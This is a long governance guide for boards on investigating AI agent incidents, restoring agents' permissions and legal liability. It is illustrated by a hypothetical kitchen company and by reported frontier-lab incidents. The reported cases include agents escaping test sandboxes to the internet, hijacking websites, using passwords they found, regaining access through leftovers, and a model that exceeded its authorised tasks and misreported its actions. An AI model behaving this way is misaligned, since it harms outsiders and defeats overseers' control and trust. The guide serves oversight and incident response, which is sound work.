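A deployer can still measure how often the behaviour occurs by running the agent many times in a copy of the situation, with the same model and with others. In one of Anthropic's replicas, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Changing models would help in a case like this, but 30% is still far too high to rely on the model's judgement.

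Some causes of an incident are in the model, and the investigator's report should identify them and go to the provider. Even then, the deployer's best remedy is usually a limit the model can't override. Anthropic, a model provider, believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet.

### Looking for similar cases and testing the fix

Once investigators know the causes, they should look for the same causes elsewhere. At the kitchen company, this means checking what the other two agents did with the shared key and whether anyone else changed an agent's instructions without approval.

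Anthropic's July search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

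Most companies will never need a search that large, but they should write down what any search excluded. If they use AI to read the logs, people should check a sample of its results, including some logs in which the AI found nothing wrong.

**Testing the fix** can take hundreds of runs. Suppose the kitchen company removes the storage target and runs the agent 20 times on a copy of its files, with no wrongful deletions. If the agent still had a 10% chance of a wrongful deletion in each run, it would pass this test about 12% of the time. The company would need about 300 clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and the runs would have to resemble the agent's real work.

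A block on deleting customer records is much easier to test, because the result does not depend on what the agent decides to do. Staff can use the agent's account to try every available way of deleting a test record and check that the system blocks each attempt.

### Who should run the review

The choice of reviewer depends mostly on whose decisions the review may have to criticise. The NTSB investigates US air accidents but neither runs nor regulates airlines. *Beyond Training* warns that without this separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports and regulators tend to politicise them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) describes the NTSB's powers to examine flight logs and maintenance records and to interview staff.

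Public databases of AI incidents have no comparable investigators, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). A company that wants an independent review therefore usually has to arrange one itself. The costs below are rough estimates for a large company and can vary widely.

| Who runs the review | When it fits | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | The harm was small and reversible, and the cause seems clear | Days of staff time | Managers may be judging their own decisions |
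| Internal audit | Breaches recur, or a manager's controls are in doubt | Weeks of work, which may delay other audits | It may lack technical skills or have approved the same controls earlier |
| An outside firm reporting to a board committee | The agent harmed outsiders or got round a control, or senior managers' decisions are in question | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars | It depends on the access and terms the company gives it |
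| A special committee of independent directors | The conduct of directors or the chief executive is in question, or a serious derivative suit is likely | Often millions of dollars, over many months | It is slow, and its members may have ties to the people they investigate |

The IT manager should not lead the review of the storage agent because the manager wrote the target that contributed to the deletion. Internal audit is a good choice unless it tested the agent's access that spring and found nothing wrong. Letting insiders investigate can also hurt directors in court, as it did in the eXp case.

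An outside firm is less independent than it looks if the security chief chooses it, edits its drafts and decides whether to hire it again. The committee should appoint the firm, and should receive its draft when management does. It should also be clear whether the firm is investigating or only checking management's findings, as CrowdStrike partly did for OpenAI.

Special committees are for the most serious cases. After Wells Fargo employees opened accounts without customers' permission, a committee of the bank's independent directors oversaw an investigation that involved 100 interviews and searches of more than 35 million documents. Few agent incidents would justify work on that scale.

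In Delaware, a special litigation committee can also investigate a derivative suit and ask the court to dismiss it. Under *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), the committee must show that it was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The court applied this test strictly to Oracle in 2003, refusing to accept two Stanford professors as independent because several defendants had close ties to the university.

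A company can use different reviewers for different parts of an investigation. Managers can make urgent repairs and draft the timeline while an outside firm checks the draft against the original logs and interviews the people involved.

### What directors should settle at the start

Directors should agree the terms in writing before the review begins, because a careful and accurate review can still miss the main question.

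**The mandate** should cover people's decisions as well as the agent's actions. If the kitchen company's board asks only how the agent deleted the records, it will learn only about a shared key and a storage target. It also needs to ask why staff allowed both and why the earlier alert had no effect. The terms of the METR and Redwood review excluded such questions about OpenAI's staff.

A narrow mandate can be reasonable for a first report. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation of a serious incident to take weeks or months and suggests that a smaller initial one could establish basic facts sooner. When the board commissions the first report, it should also set a date for the wider review, which may otherwise never happen.

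Reviewers should be able to see the original logs, interview staff privately and choose their own samples. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. The company should also keep the model available for reviewers to run, or ask its provider to do so. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

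The review should cover events from the time the company first gave the agent its access. A review of the storage agent that covered only the day of the deletion would miss the alert nine days before, the new target three weeks before, and the original decision to share the key.

The reviewers should also receive a list of other known incidents, because directors who hear about only one can't judge whether it is part of a pattern. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, and OpenAI had chosen not to disclose the hijackings.

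Publication terms affect how far outsiders can trust the result. Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August risk report had quite different terms, although neither was an incident investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. The reviewers state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

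For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The right to make those disclosures is a sensible minimum for any review a company plans to publish. An ordinary company may have good reasons to keep the full report private, including legal privilege, but the committee should always receive an unredacted copy.

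### Checking that the fixes were made

Reviewers can usually only recommend changes. The NTSB, for example, can't order airlines to make changes and relies on the aviation regulator to write new rules. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes giving a government agency the power to make AI providers adopt its recommendations after an incident. A board can already require its own company to adopt a reviewer's recommendations, and should give each fix an owner and a deadline.

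The NTSB tracks its recommendations and judges for itself whether the response to each was acceptable. An audit committee can do the same, so that the manager responsible for a fix does not decide when it is finished. COSO recommends that companies keep owners' sign-offs together with supporting evidence.

Internal audit should try the storage agent's old key on every folder it used to open, because a sign-off that the agent has a new key does not prove that the old one has stopped working. The auditors should return a few months later, preferably when another project is running late, and check whether anyone has changed an agent's instructions without approval.

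The committee should also see every recommendation that management rejected or replaced with something cheaper, along with the reasons. Otherwise they could drop off the list of outstanding fixes without any director agreeing.

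## When should an agent lose its permissions, and who may restore them?

The kitchen company's purchasing agent found a supplier's password in an old email and tried to log in. The supplier's system rejected the attempt, so nobody lost anything. The company should still carry out a permission reset, rather than add a line to the agent's instructions and return it to work on Monday, as the head of purchasing would like. In a reset, the company withdraws all the agent's access, reviews what happened, and then grants access again, usually in a narrower form.

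How many permissions an agent loses should depend on the breach. If an agent submits one invoice above its limit and accepts the refusal, it can keep working while its owner finds out why it happened. If it overpays refunds, staff can withdraw the refund permission and leave the rest. But if it has bypassed a control or tried to, may have broken the law, or has put outsiders at risk, staff should withdraw all its permissions because they no longer know which are safe.

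Few laws require any of this. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to suspend one if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Such systems will also have to let a person halt them safely. These rules do not cover an ordinary purchasing agent.

### From the first stop to a new account

Staff stop the agent first, but that doesn't stop everything it has started. A purchasing agent, for example, may have orders waiting in a queue and a deposit that the bank will pay on Friday. Staff have to hold the orders and the payment, note which tasks the agent left half done, and copy its records for the investigators.

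Next, they revoke its keys and end its sessions. When a program logs in with a key, many systems give it a temporary token that proves its identity for the next hour or day, and the token may keep working after they revoke the key. The company can't cancel the supplier's password, so it has to ask the supplier to change it. It then has to delete the copies in the email and in any notes the agent has stored.

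Staff then look for copies of the agent and for sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts and gives some of its own access. IMDA warns that current login systems, which are mostly built around individual people, have difficulty with this. A search by name would miss copies running under other names, so staff should look for every program that has used the agent's keys. They should also look for anything the agent left behind, since OpenAI's agents used such leftovers to regain access in July.

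With everything off, the company compares the access it had granted with the access the job needs:

| Permission before the incident | Use in the past 90 days | What the job needs | After the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all the purchasing department's email | Daily | Quotes and order confirmations | A separate mailbox that receives only those |
| Open any website | Daily | The catalogues of 40 suppliers | Those 40 sites |
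| Order up to $25,000 from any supplier | Daily, nearly always under $2,000 | Routine restocking | Up to $2,000, from existing suppliers |
| Change suppliers' contact details | Never | Nothing | None |
| Pay deposits of up to $25,000 | Twice a week | Deposits for a few suppliers | Up to $5,000, against an approved order |

The agent's owner should fill in the third column before looking at the second. Logs show what an agent used, which may be more than it needed, because agents often use whatever helps them finish a task.

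Nobody can predict every permission a flexible agent will need. It is probably best to start with too little access and give the agent a way to ask a person for more, which IMDA also recommends. The company can then use each request to learn more about what the job requires.

The agent should return to service with a new account, because an old one may carry access that somebody granted years ago and forgot. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, which the company can trace to a responsible person or department. The agent's permissions should expire and should not exceed those of the person who authorises them.

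In one of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and sets limits on expense claims and the total amount transferred. Secure hardware blocks anything else. The agent has no authority the following month unless the director issues a new credential, so the company doesn't rely on anyone remembering to revoke its permissions.

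Before the purchasing agent does any real work, staff should use its new account to try opening websites that aren't on the list. They should also plant a fake supplier password in a test mailbox and see whether the agent tries it. If it doesn't, that is encouraging but not conclusive, since Anthropic found that a model's behaviour can depend on whether it classifies a situation as real. The agent then gets its permissions back in stages, while staff watch for the same behaviour. The company should decide beforehand what would make it stop the agent again.

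### Why new instructions are not a reset

Telling the agent never to use another person's password is easy and worth doing. But if that is the only change, the agent can still read the whole department's email, open any website and pay $25,000. It could also get access in a way the new instruction doesn't cover, such as asking the supplier's system to send a password reset link to the mailbox it reads.

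The same instructions may affect a model's actions differently from one time to the next, whereas a separate system enforces the model's permissions regardless of what it tries to do. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, says, "A prompt is not a control." IMDA also prefers access controls to written instructions, partly because people write instructions differently.

Sometimes the instructions caused the problem, as with the storage agent's target of cutting storage by 20%, and the company does have to rewrite them. Some limits are also hard to turn into permissions. The purchasing agent may need to email suppliers, and no access setting can reliably stop it from promising one of them next year's business. For limits like this, IMDA advises more monitoring or human review.

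### What NIST, Singapore and Microsoft recommend

NIST has not yet issued guidance on agents' access. The draft by Booth and colleagues proposes a project and asks industry how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. It suggests applying existing standards, including one that could create and cancel an agent's identity across several systems at once. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of a November talk on NIST's next steps (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). If an audit committee hears that the company "follows NIST" on agent access, it should ask management which document that refers to.

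Singapore's framework, which IMDA last updated in June 2026, is voluntary but much more specific. It recommends a central system that issues and tracks every agent's identity and permissions, so that a company can notice anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, but serious ones may require halting the agent until a person has assessed them.

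Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, takes a more absolute position on stopping models. In an October essay, he argued that companies should treat advanced models as potential insider threats and build an "emergency brake". Mijares Torres (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*, reports that he wants an authorised person always to be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. Nadella also wrote that a model should not be able to grant itself permissions or override its safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats* (2026).

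Microsoft sells AI models and infrastructure to companies, so it may profit from demand for such controls. The advice is still sound. It is also compatible with Singapore's, because a company can have the ability to stop an agent at all times and use it only when an alert is serious enough.

Nadella's rule depends on the authorised person being awake and paying attention. IMDA's useful answer is to block actions by default when their approvers can't be reached.

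There is much less advice about switching an agent back on. The closest is IMDA's advice that a change to an agent's autonomy may need a full governance review.

### Who may stop an agent, and who may bring it back

Any member of staff on duty should be able to stop an agent at once, without asking its owner. Stopping it by mistake usually loses a few hours of work, but letting it continue may do harm that nobody can undo. The company should make clear that it won't punish anyone for an honest false alarm.

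Good monitoring doesn't guarantee a quick stop. When an OpenAI agent reached the internet on 20 September, the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff took about five times the allowed time.

Restoring an agent's permissions should take longer and involve more people than removing them. For one of its internal models, OpenAI built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alert was false. Letting the user decide is reasonable when the alert is doubtful and the work is routine. After a real breach, someone else should decide, because the user wants the job finished.

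A named executive outside the team that uses the agent should approve restoring its permissions. Thoughtworks advises giving every agent one accountable person and a named approver for material changes, and says a committee can't fill the accountable role. The security chief should also have to agree. COSO similarly wants more than one party to approve changes to an agent's limits.

The board's role is to set the conditions for restoring an agent's permissions in advance. If an agent got round a control, the board might bar its return until staff have shown that its old keys no longer work, somebody outside the business unit has tested its new limits, and the company has either found the cause or blocked the behaviour. The board, or the committee that oversees agents, then receives the test results, the approver's name and a list of any conditions that management did not meet.

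OpenAI set conditions of this sort in September. It said it would resume work on its most capable models only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, according to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). Stating the conditions before the restart was an improvement on July, when OpenAI restored another model without a formal standard. But OpenAI didn't say what red-teaming result would count as a pass, and a board should ask for that too.

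Some directors will object that good governance leaves decisions about an agent's permissions to management, and in ordinary cases they are right. Directors know less than the security chief about which permissions an agent needs. If they approve its access and it fails again, they also have to judge their own decision. Delaware law doesn't forbid the board from making these decisions, since the corporation statute says that a company's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board.

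The objection is weaker for the most serious cases. Directors who know that an agent has broken into another company's systems are in effect deciding whether it may continue, even if they never vote on it. The decision should reach the committee in any of these situations:

- The agent seriously harmed outsiders or may have broken the law.
- It failed again after a reset.
- Management wants to waive one of the board's conditions.
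- The executive who would approve its return may be responsible for the failure.

Even then, the directors should decide only whether the company uses an agent for this job, and on what terms. The security chief can decide which folders it may open. This fits the division of roles KPMG recommends.

### A purchasing agent returns in three stages

Because the failed login was a serious near miss, management decides on the agent's return and the audit committee's chair receives the evidence. The agent gets back its permissions to read, order and pay one at a time.

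| Stage | What the agent may do | Conditions for starting | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Read its new mailbox and the 40 catalogues, and suggest orders for staff to place | The supplier has changed its password, the agent's old keys fail, and the new blocks and the fake-password test give clean results | The security chief |
| 2. Order | Place up to 20 orders a day of up to $2,000 each, with existing suppliers | At least 300 suggestions over three weeks, with no attempt to go beyond its access and few errors in the orders | The finance director, with the security chief's agreement |
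| 3. Pay | Also pay deposits of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day, against approved orders | Eight weeks of orders with no attempt to go beyond its access, and internal audit has tested the payment limits | The chief executive, after the audit committee's chair has received the evidence |

The agent needed only an email and an open internet connection to attempt the login, so the company restricts its access to both before stage 1, even though reading seems the safest permission. In stage 1, the agent can recommend a transaction but not carry it out, which is how Nadella suggests a model can work, according to Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls*.

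The stages also limit how much money is at risk. Before the incident, the agent could place 20 orders a day of up to $25,000 each, and staff checked them once a week, so it could have ordered $2.5 million of goods before anyone looked. In stage 2, daily checks limit unnoticed orders to $40,000. The deposits in stage 3 add $25,000.

Different failures should have different consequences. If the agent orders the wrong size of screw, it stays in its current stage for longer. If it tries another login that nobody gave it, staff switch it off and start a second reset, which goes to the committee.

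The company should monitor its reviewers as well as its agent. If staff reject 6% of the agent's suggestions in the first week and none in the third, the agent may have improved, or the staff may have stopped reading the suggestions. IMDA suggests tracking how often people overrule an agent and how long each review takes. The company could also insert a few obviously wrong suggestions to see which reviewers notice.

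Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, took a similar approach when it introduced AI coding agents in October 2025. It first gave them only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built the controls it would need for a wider release. This method also suits bringing an agent back after a failure.

The kitchen company may decide never to start stage 3. The agent pays about two deposits a week, which would take a clerk perhaps 20 minutes. That is a small saving in return for letting one agent both order goods and pay for them.

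### If the business depends on the agent

Stopping the purchasing agent adds fairly little work for staff. If it places 20 orders a day and each takes a person 15 minutes, three weeks without it adds 75 hours, or a little over half of one employee's time.

The payments agent would be much harder to replace. If it makes 10,000 payments a month and each takes five minutes by hand, the company would need about five more full-time staff to do the work. At 40,000 payments, it would need about 21. As the company gives the agent more work without adding manual capacity, stopping the agent becomes less practical and staff become more reluctant to do it.

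To limit disruption when it stops an agent from making payments, a company could let the agent keep preparing them for people to release, pay only urgent invoices for a few days, or use conventional software for the simplest payments. Some staff still need to know how to do the work. IMDA warns that staff can lose basic skills once agents take over routine tasks, so the finance team could process a small share of payments by hand every month.

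A second supplier's model helps if the first model is at fault or becomes unavailable. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to cut off access to its two flagship models. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* reports that Nadella wrote days later that the ability to switch models is a test of a company's control. Switching models does little to fix a problem with the agent's keys or instructions, because the replacement would inherit them.

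Stopping some agents suddenly is dangerous. If an agent adjusts the temperature of a vaccine store, switching it off might spoil the vaccines. The stop should instead hold the last safe setting and block any changes until a person takes over. Engineers have to build this before the agent goes live.

OpenAI's experience shows that a pause can delay research and that it is useful to be able to pause only part of the work. In August, many of its research workloads were still waiting for safer environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Fortune reported that work on products for customers continued. OpenAI expects to pause again as new problems emerge, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

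Other companies should plan for repeated stops too. Before the board lets the business rely on an agent, it should ask how long the company could manage without the agent, and whether anyone has tested this. If the company could manage for less than a day, it needs a better fallback before it gives the agent more work.

### When the agent should stay off

A company may decide not to bring an agent back after a reset. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would not resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. The company could close the gap in its network without resuming that model's training.

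Three days after announcing that pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. No customer lost access, because the model had not been deployed. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation.

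According to Mint, Astra had also become better at persisting with difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that improvement against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. A company choosing a model for its agents faces the same trade-off. The kitchen company wants a purchasing agent that keeps looking for an out-of-stock part, but not one that looks for a password when it is locked out of a system.

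A newer model may be worse in this respect. Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. If the kitchen company's supplier updates the model behind the purchasing agent during stage 2, the company should therefore return the agent to stage 1 and repeat the tests.

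## Who is legally liable for what an agent did outside its scope?

The deployer, the company that put the agent to use, is usually liable for what the agent did, and sometimes the provider that supplied it is too. Current law does not treat an AI agent as a person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money of its own to pay damages. Any claim has to be made against a company or a human being. Resetting the agent's permissions limits what it can do next but does not remove liability for what it has already done.

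The word "agent" is misleading here because software is not a person. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) explains that agency law covers a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another person will act under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when it malfunctions in a way nobody expected.

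California law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls this a "simple but powerful guardrail", but the law only removes one defence and does not itself make anyone liable. A company can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

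### Does a forbidden deal bind the company?

Agency law distinguishes two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what the principal has allowed. Apparent authority is what an outsider reasonably believes the principal has allowed, because of something the principal said or did. A spending limit in an agent's instructions restricts only its actual authority, since suppliers never see those instructions.

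Apparent authority puts most of the risk on the company because, according to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the principal is responsible for managing how its agent appears to others. In an example from the slides *Delegating to Machines*, a merchant trusts an order because it came through the user's authenticated account.

Judges developed these rules for human agents and may apply them to software only by analogy. A court could instead treat the software as a tool, like a fax machine, and ask whether a reasonable supplier would have understood the message as the company's acceptance. The two approaches will often give the same answer. Under either, the company's best argument is that the supplier knew, or should have realised, that something was wrong.

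US electronic-transactions law helps suppliers show that a contract exists even when no person reviewed it. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), and Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* describes New York's separate statute. Under Maine's version of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that UETA defines electronic agents broadly enough to include older procurement software, and concludes that AI agents can probably bind their users.

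A company therefore can't escape a contract just because no employee read it. But UETA doesn't cover what happens when an agent exceeds its limit. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) considers this case and points to UETA's rule on errors, which allows some transactions to be reversed. The rule mainly protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software and gets no chance to correct it. It would help a shopper who typed 100 instead of 10, but probably not a company whose own agent ordered too much.

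TinyFish's *The load bearing word* reports that a 1999 memorandum urged UETA's drafters to treat an electronic agent's operations as its user's acts, but to keep defences for lack of authority, malfunction, hijacking and "unpredictable operation". The final statute contains no such list. The same newsletter reports that the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think a company that deploys contracting agents can't escape liability by saying it didn't know what its system was doing, because contract law depends on what a party appears to agree to.

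The closest appeal ruling is Singapore's *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). A fault at a cryptocurrency exchange caused trading programs to make deals at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled them. The Court of Appeal held that the exchange had no right to cancel. To decide whether the party that gained had known of the mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew when writing the software. That test works for a program with fixed rules but is much harder to apply to an agent built on a generative model, because no programmer chose how it would respond to a particular offer.

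A company can also bind itself to an unauthorised order afterwards by keeping and using the goods. The cheapest protection is to tell regular suppliers in writing what the agent may order and whom to call about anything larger. A supplier that has read this can hardly claim it believed the agent had wider authority.

### What a chatbot cost Air Canada

Jake Moffatt booked flights to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot had said customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt claimed $880.

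In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot's statements accurate. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but Rivers found that this did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to trust one part of its website over another.

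Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision is more useful than most AI cases because it was a final ruling on the facts, but it came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, neither explaining why it shouldn't be liable for the chatbot nor producing the contract terms it relied on.

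The case concerned a false statement by a chatbot, and nobody claimed that the chatbot had made a forbidden deal. It leaves open who is liable when a customer has good reason to doubt the software, for instance because it offers a $3,000 oven for a dollar, and whether the company that built a chatbot must pay part of the damages.

### Negligence and product liability

When an agent injures somebody who has no contract with the company, the usual claim is negligence. According to Keith (2026), in *Panel*, the claimant must show a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official, told the same panel that lawyers will pursue the company rather than the model.

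Suppose the kitchen company can't restore the warranty records its storage agent deleted. An oven then turns out to be dangerous, and a buyer the company couldn't warn is burned. The buyer's lawyer would point to the key that three agents shared, and a court could easily find that giving each agent its own key would have been a reasonable precaution.

Blycha and colleagues argue that a company can't escape liability just because nobody could have predicted what its agent would do. The legal test, they say, is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. An agent's unpredictability is then part of the risk a company accepts by using it. The argument gets stronger with each published incident, because companies now know that agents delete files and use passwords they find.

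Victims cannot always recover their losses through a negligence claim. An employer normally pays for an employee's wrongdoing on the job, even if the employer was careful. An AI agent is not an employee, so a victim may have to prove that someone at the company was careless, and can end up worse off than if an employee had done the same thing. US courts also generally reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, so a shop that loses a week's sales because of another company's agent would usually need a contract to sue under.

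Strict product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. US law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product. Florida pleaded both negligence and strict liability against OpenAI in June, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but that suit is about ChatGPT's effects on the public, not an agent acting outside its authorised scope.

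The revised EU Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software and AI, that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. A victim must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not fault. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer may be liable for defects that arise from what the software learns later.

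If the kitchen company let an agent adjust internet-connected ovens, and the agent raised a temperature limit and started a fire, an injured cook could sue the company as the oven's manufacturer. The provider might also be liable if its software was a defective component. Neither could exclude the cook's claim by contract.

The directive would not cover most of the incidents directors are likely to see. It compensates individuals for injury, damage to property and loss of data, but excludes property and data used only for work. It does not compensate companies, so a supplier that an agent failed to pay could not claim under it. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, so fault claims depend on each country's law.

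### Why hacking laws fit badly

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Nobody at the kitchen company intended the purchasing agent to try a supplier's password. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that prosecutors must be ready to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge" for such incidents under the current statute.

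The law professor Paul Ohm argued at a Senate hearing in September that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the reports on the Hugging Face attack would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached.

Some defence lawyers think companies are more exposed than this suggests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that switching off a model's safeguards while leaving it a route to the internet could fall under the CFAA's provision on reckless damage. But that provision also requires the defendant to have accessed the computer intentionally, which is the difficult part to prove.

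They also cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across US computers and did more damage than he had planned. His case differs because he meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) distinguishes three situations. If someone tells an agent to hack, the agent is a tool and the person is guilty. If someone gives vague instructions to an agent with known hacking skills, guilt depends on whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to count as knowing. If nobody could have expected the intrusion, criminal intent is very hard to prove. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, so a manager who refuses to look at the logs may still be liable.

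Earlier warnings could move a company from the last situation to the second. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know. This is persuasive for negligence but goes too far for a crime, because knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing that this one would. FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would go after people who build models to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). An executive order in June made AI-enabled hacking a priority for prosecutors, but it can't change what they have to prove.

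The CFAA also lets victims sue for losses if they can show a violation. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon objected to an AI browser that logged in to customers' accounts with their permission and shopped for them. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Amazon was likely to win on some claims because the access had continued after Amazon expressly forbade it. According to Alston & Bird, the injunction is on hold while an appeals court considers it. Perplexity wanted its browser to enter those accounts, so the case offers little guidance on intrusions that nobody planned. It does show that a company should make sure its agent stays out of a system when clearly told to.

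A test closer to the OpenAI facts may come from California. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September under the state's computer-access law. The group seeks a court order, not damages, to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

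UK law has the same difficulty, because the Computer Misuse Act requires the defendant to intend to gain access and to know that the access is unauthorised.

### Regulators look at what the company did

Consumer protection law avoids the problem of intent. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers who instruct agents, and that the FTC's existing power over companies that hide data breaches might also apply to those developers (Reuters, carried by CNA as *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*).

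His example is the easy case, a tool that follows its instructions. He also said that audit trails from AI incidents had shown systems carrying out their instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face attack, where some agents wrote that they might be outside their scope. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the example, since a company also chooses what access to give a tool that doesn't follow its instructions.

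These remarks were made at a conference and are not binding. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, overstates them by saying they create a national standard in practice, under which companies need tamper-proof logs of who authorised each task and what limits applied. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. To show that a practice is unfair, it has to prove substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, which may be difficult because Hugging Face is a business.

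California's suit against OpenAI relies on different theories. It alleges that the company created a public nuisance and misled people about safety, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices it is challenging. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

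### When the provider can be sued

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software. He was rejected every time, once at 1:30 in the morning. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday responded that it only supplies software and that employers make the hiring decisions.

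In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let much of the case against Workday proceed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* and ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. She applied the term to the company and did not hold that software can be an agent.

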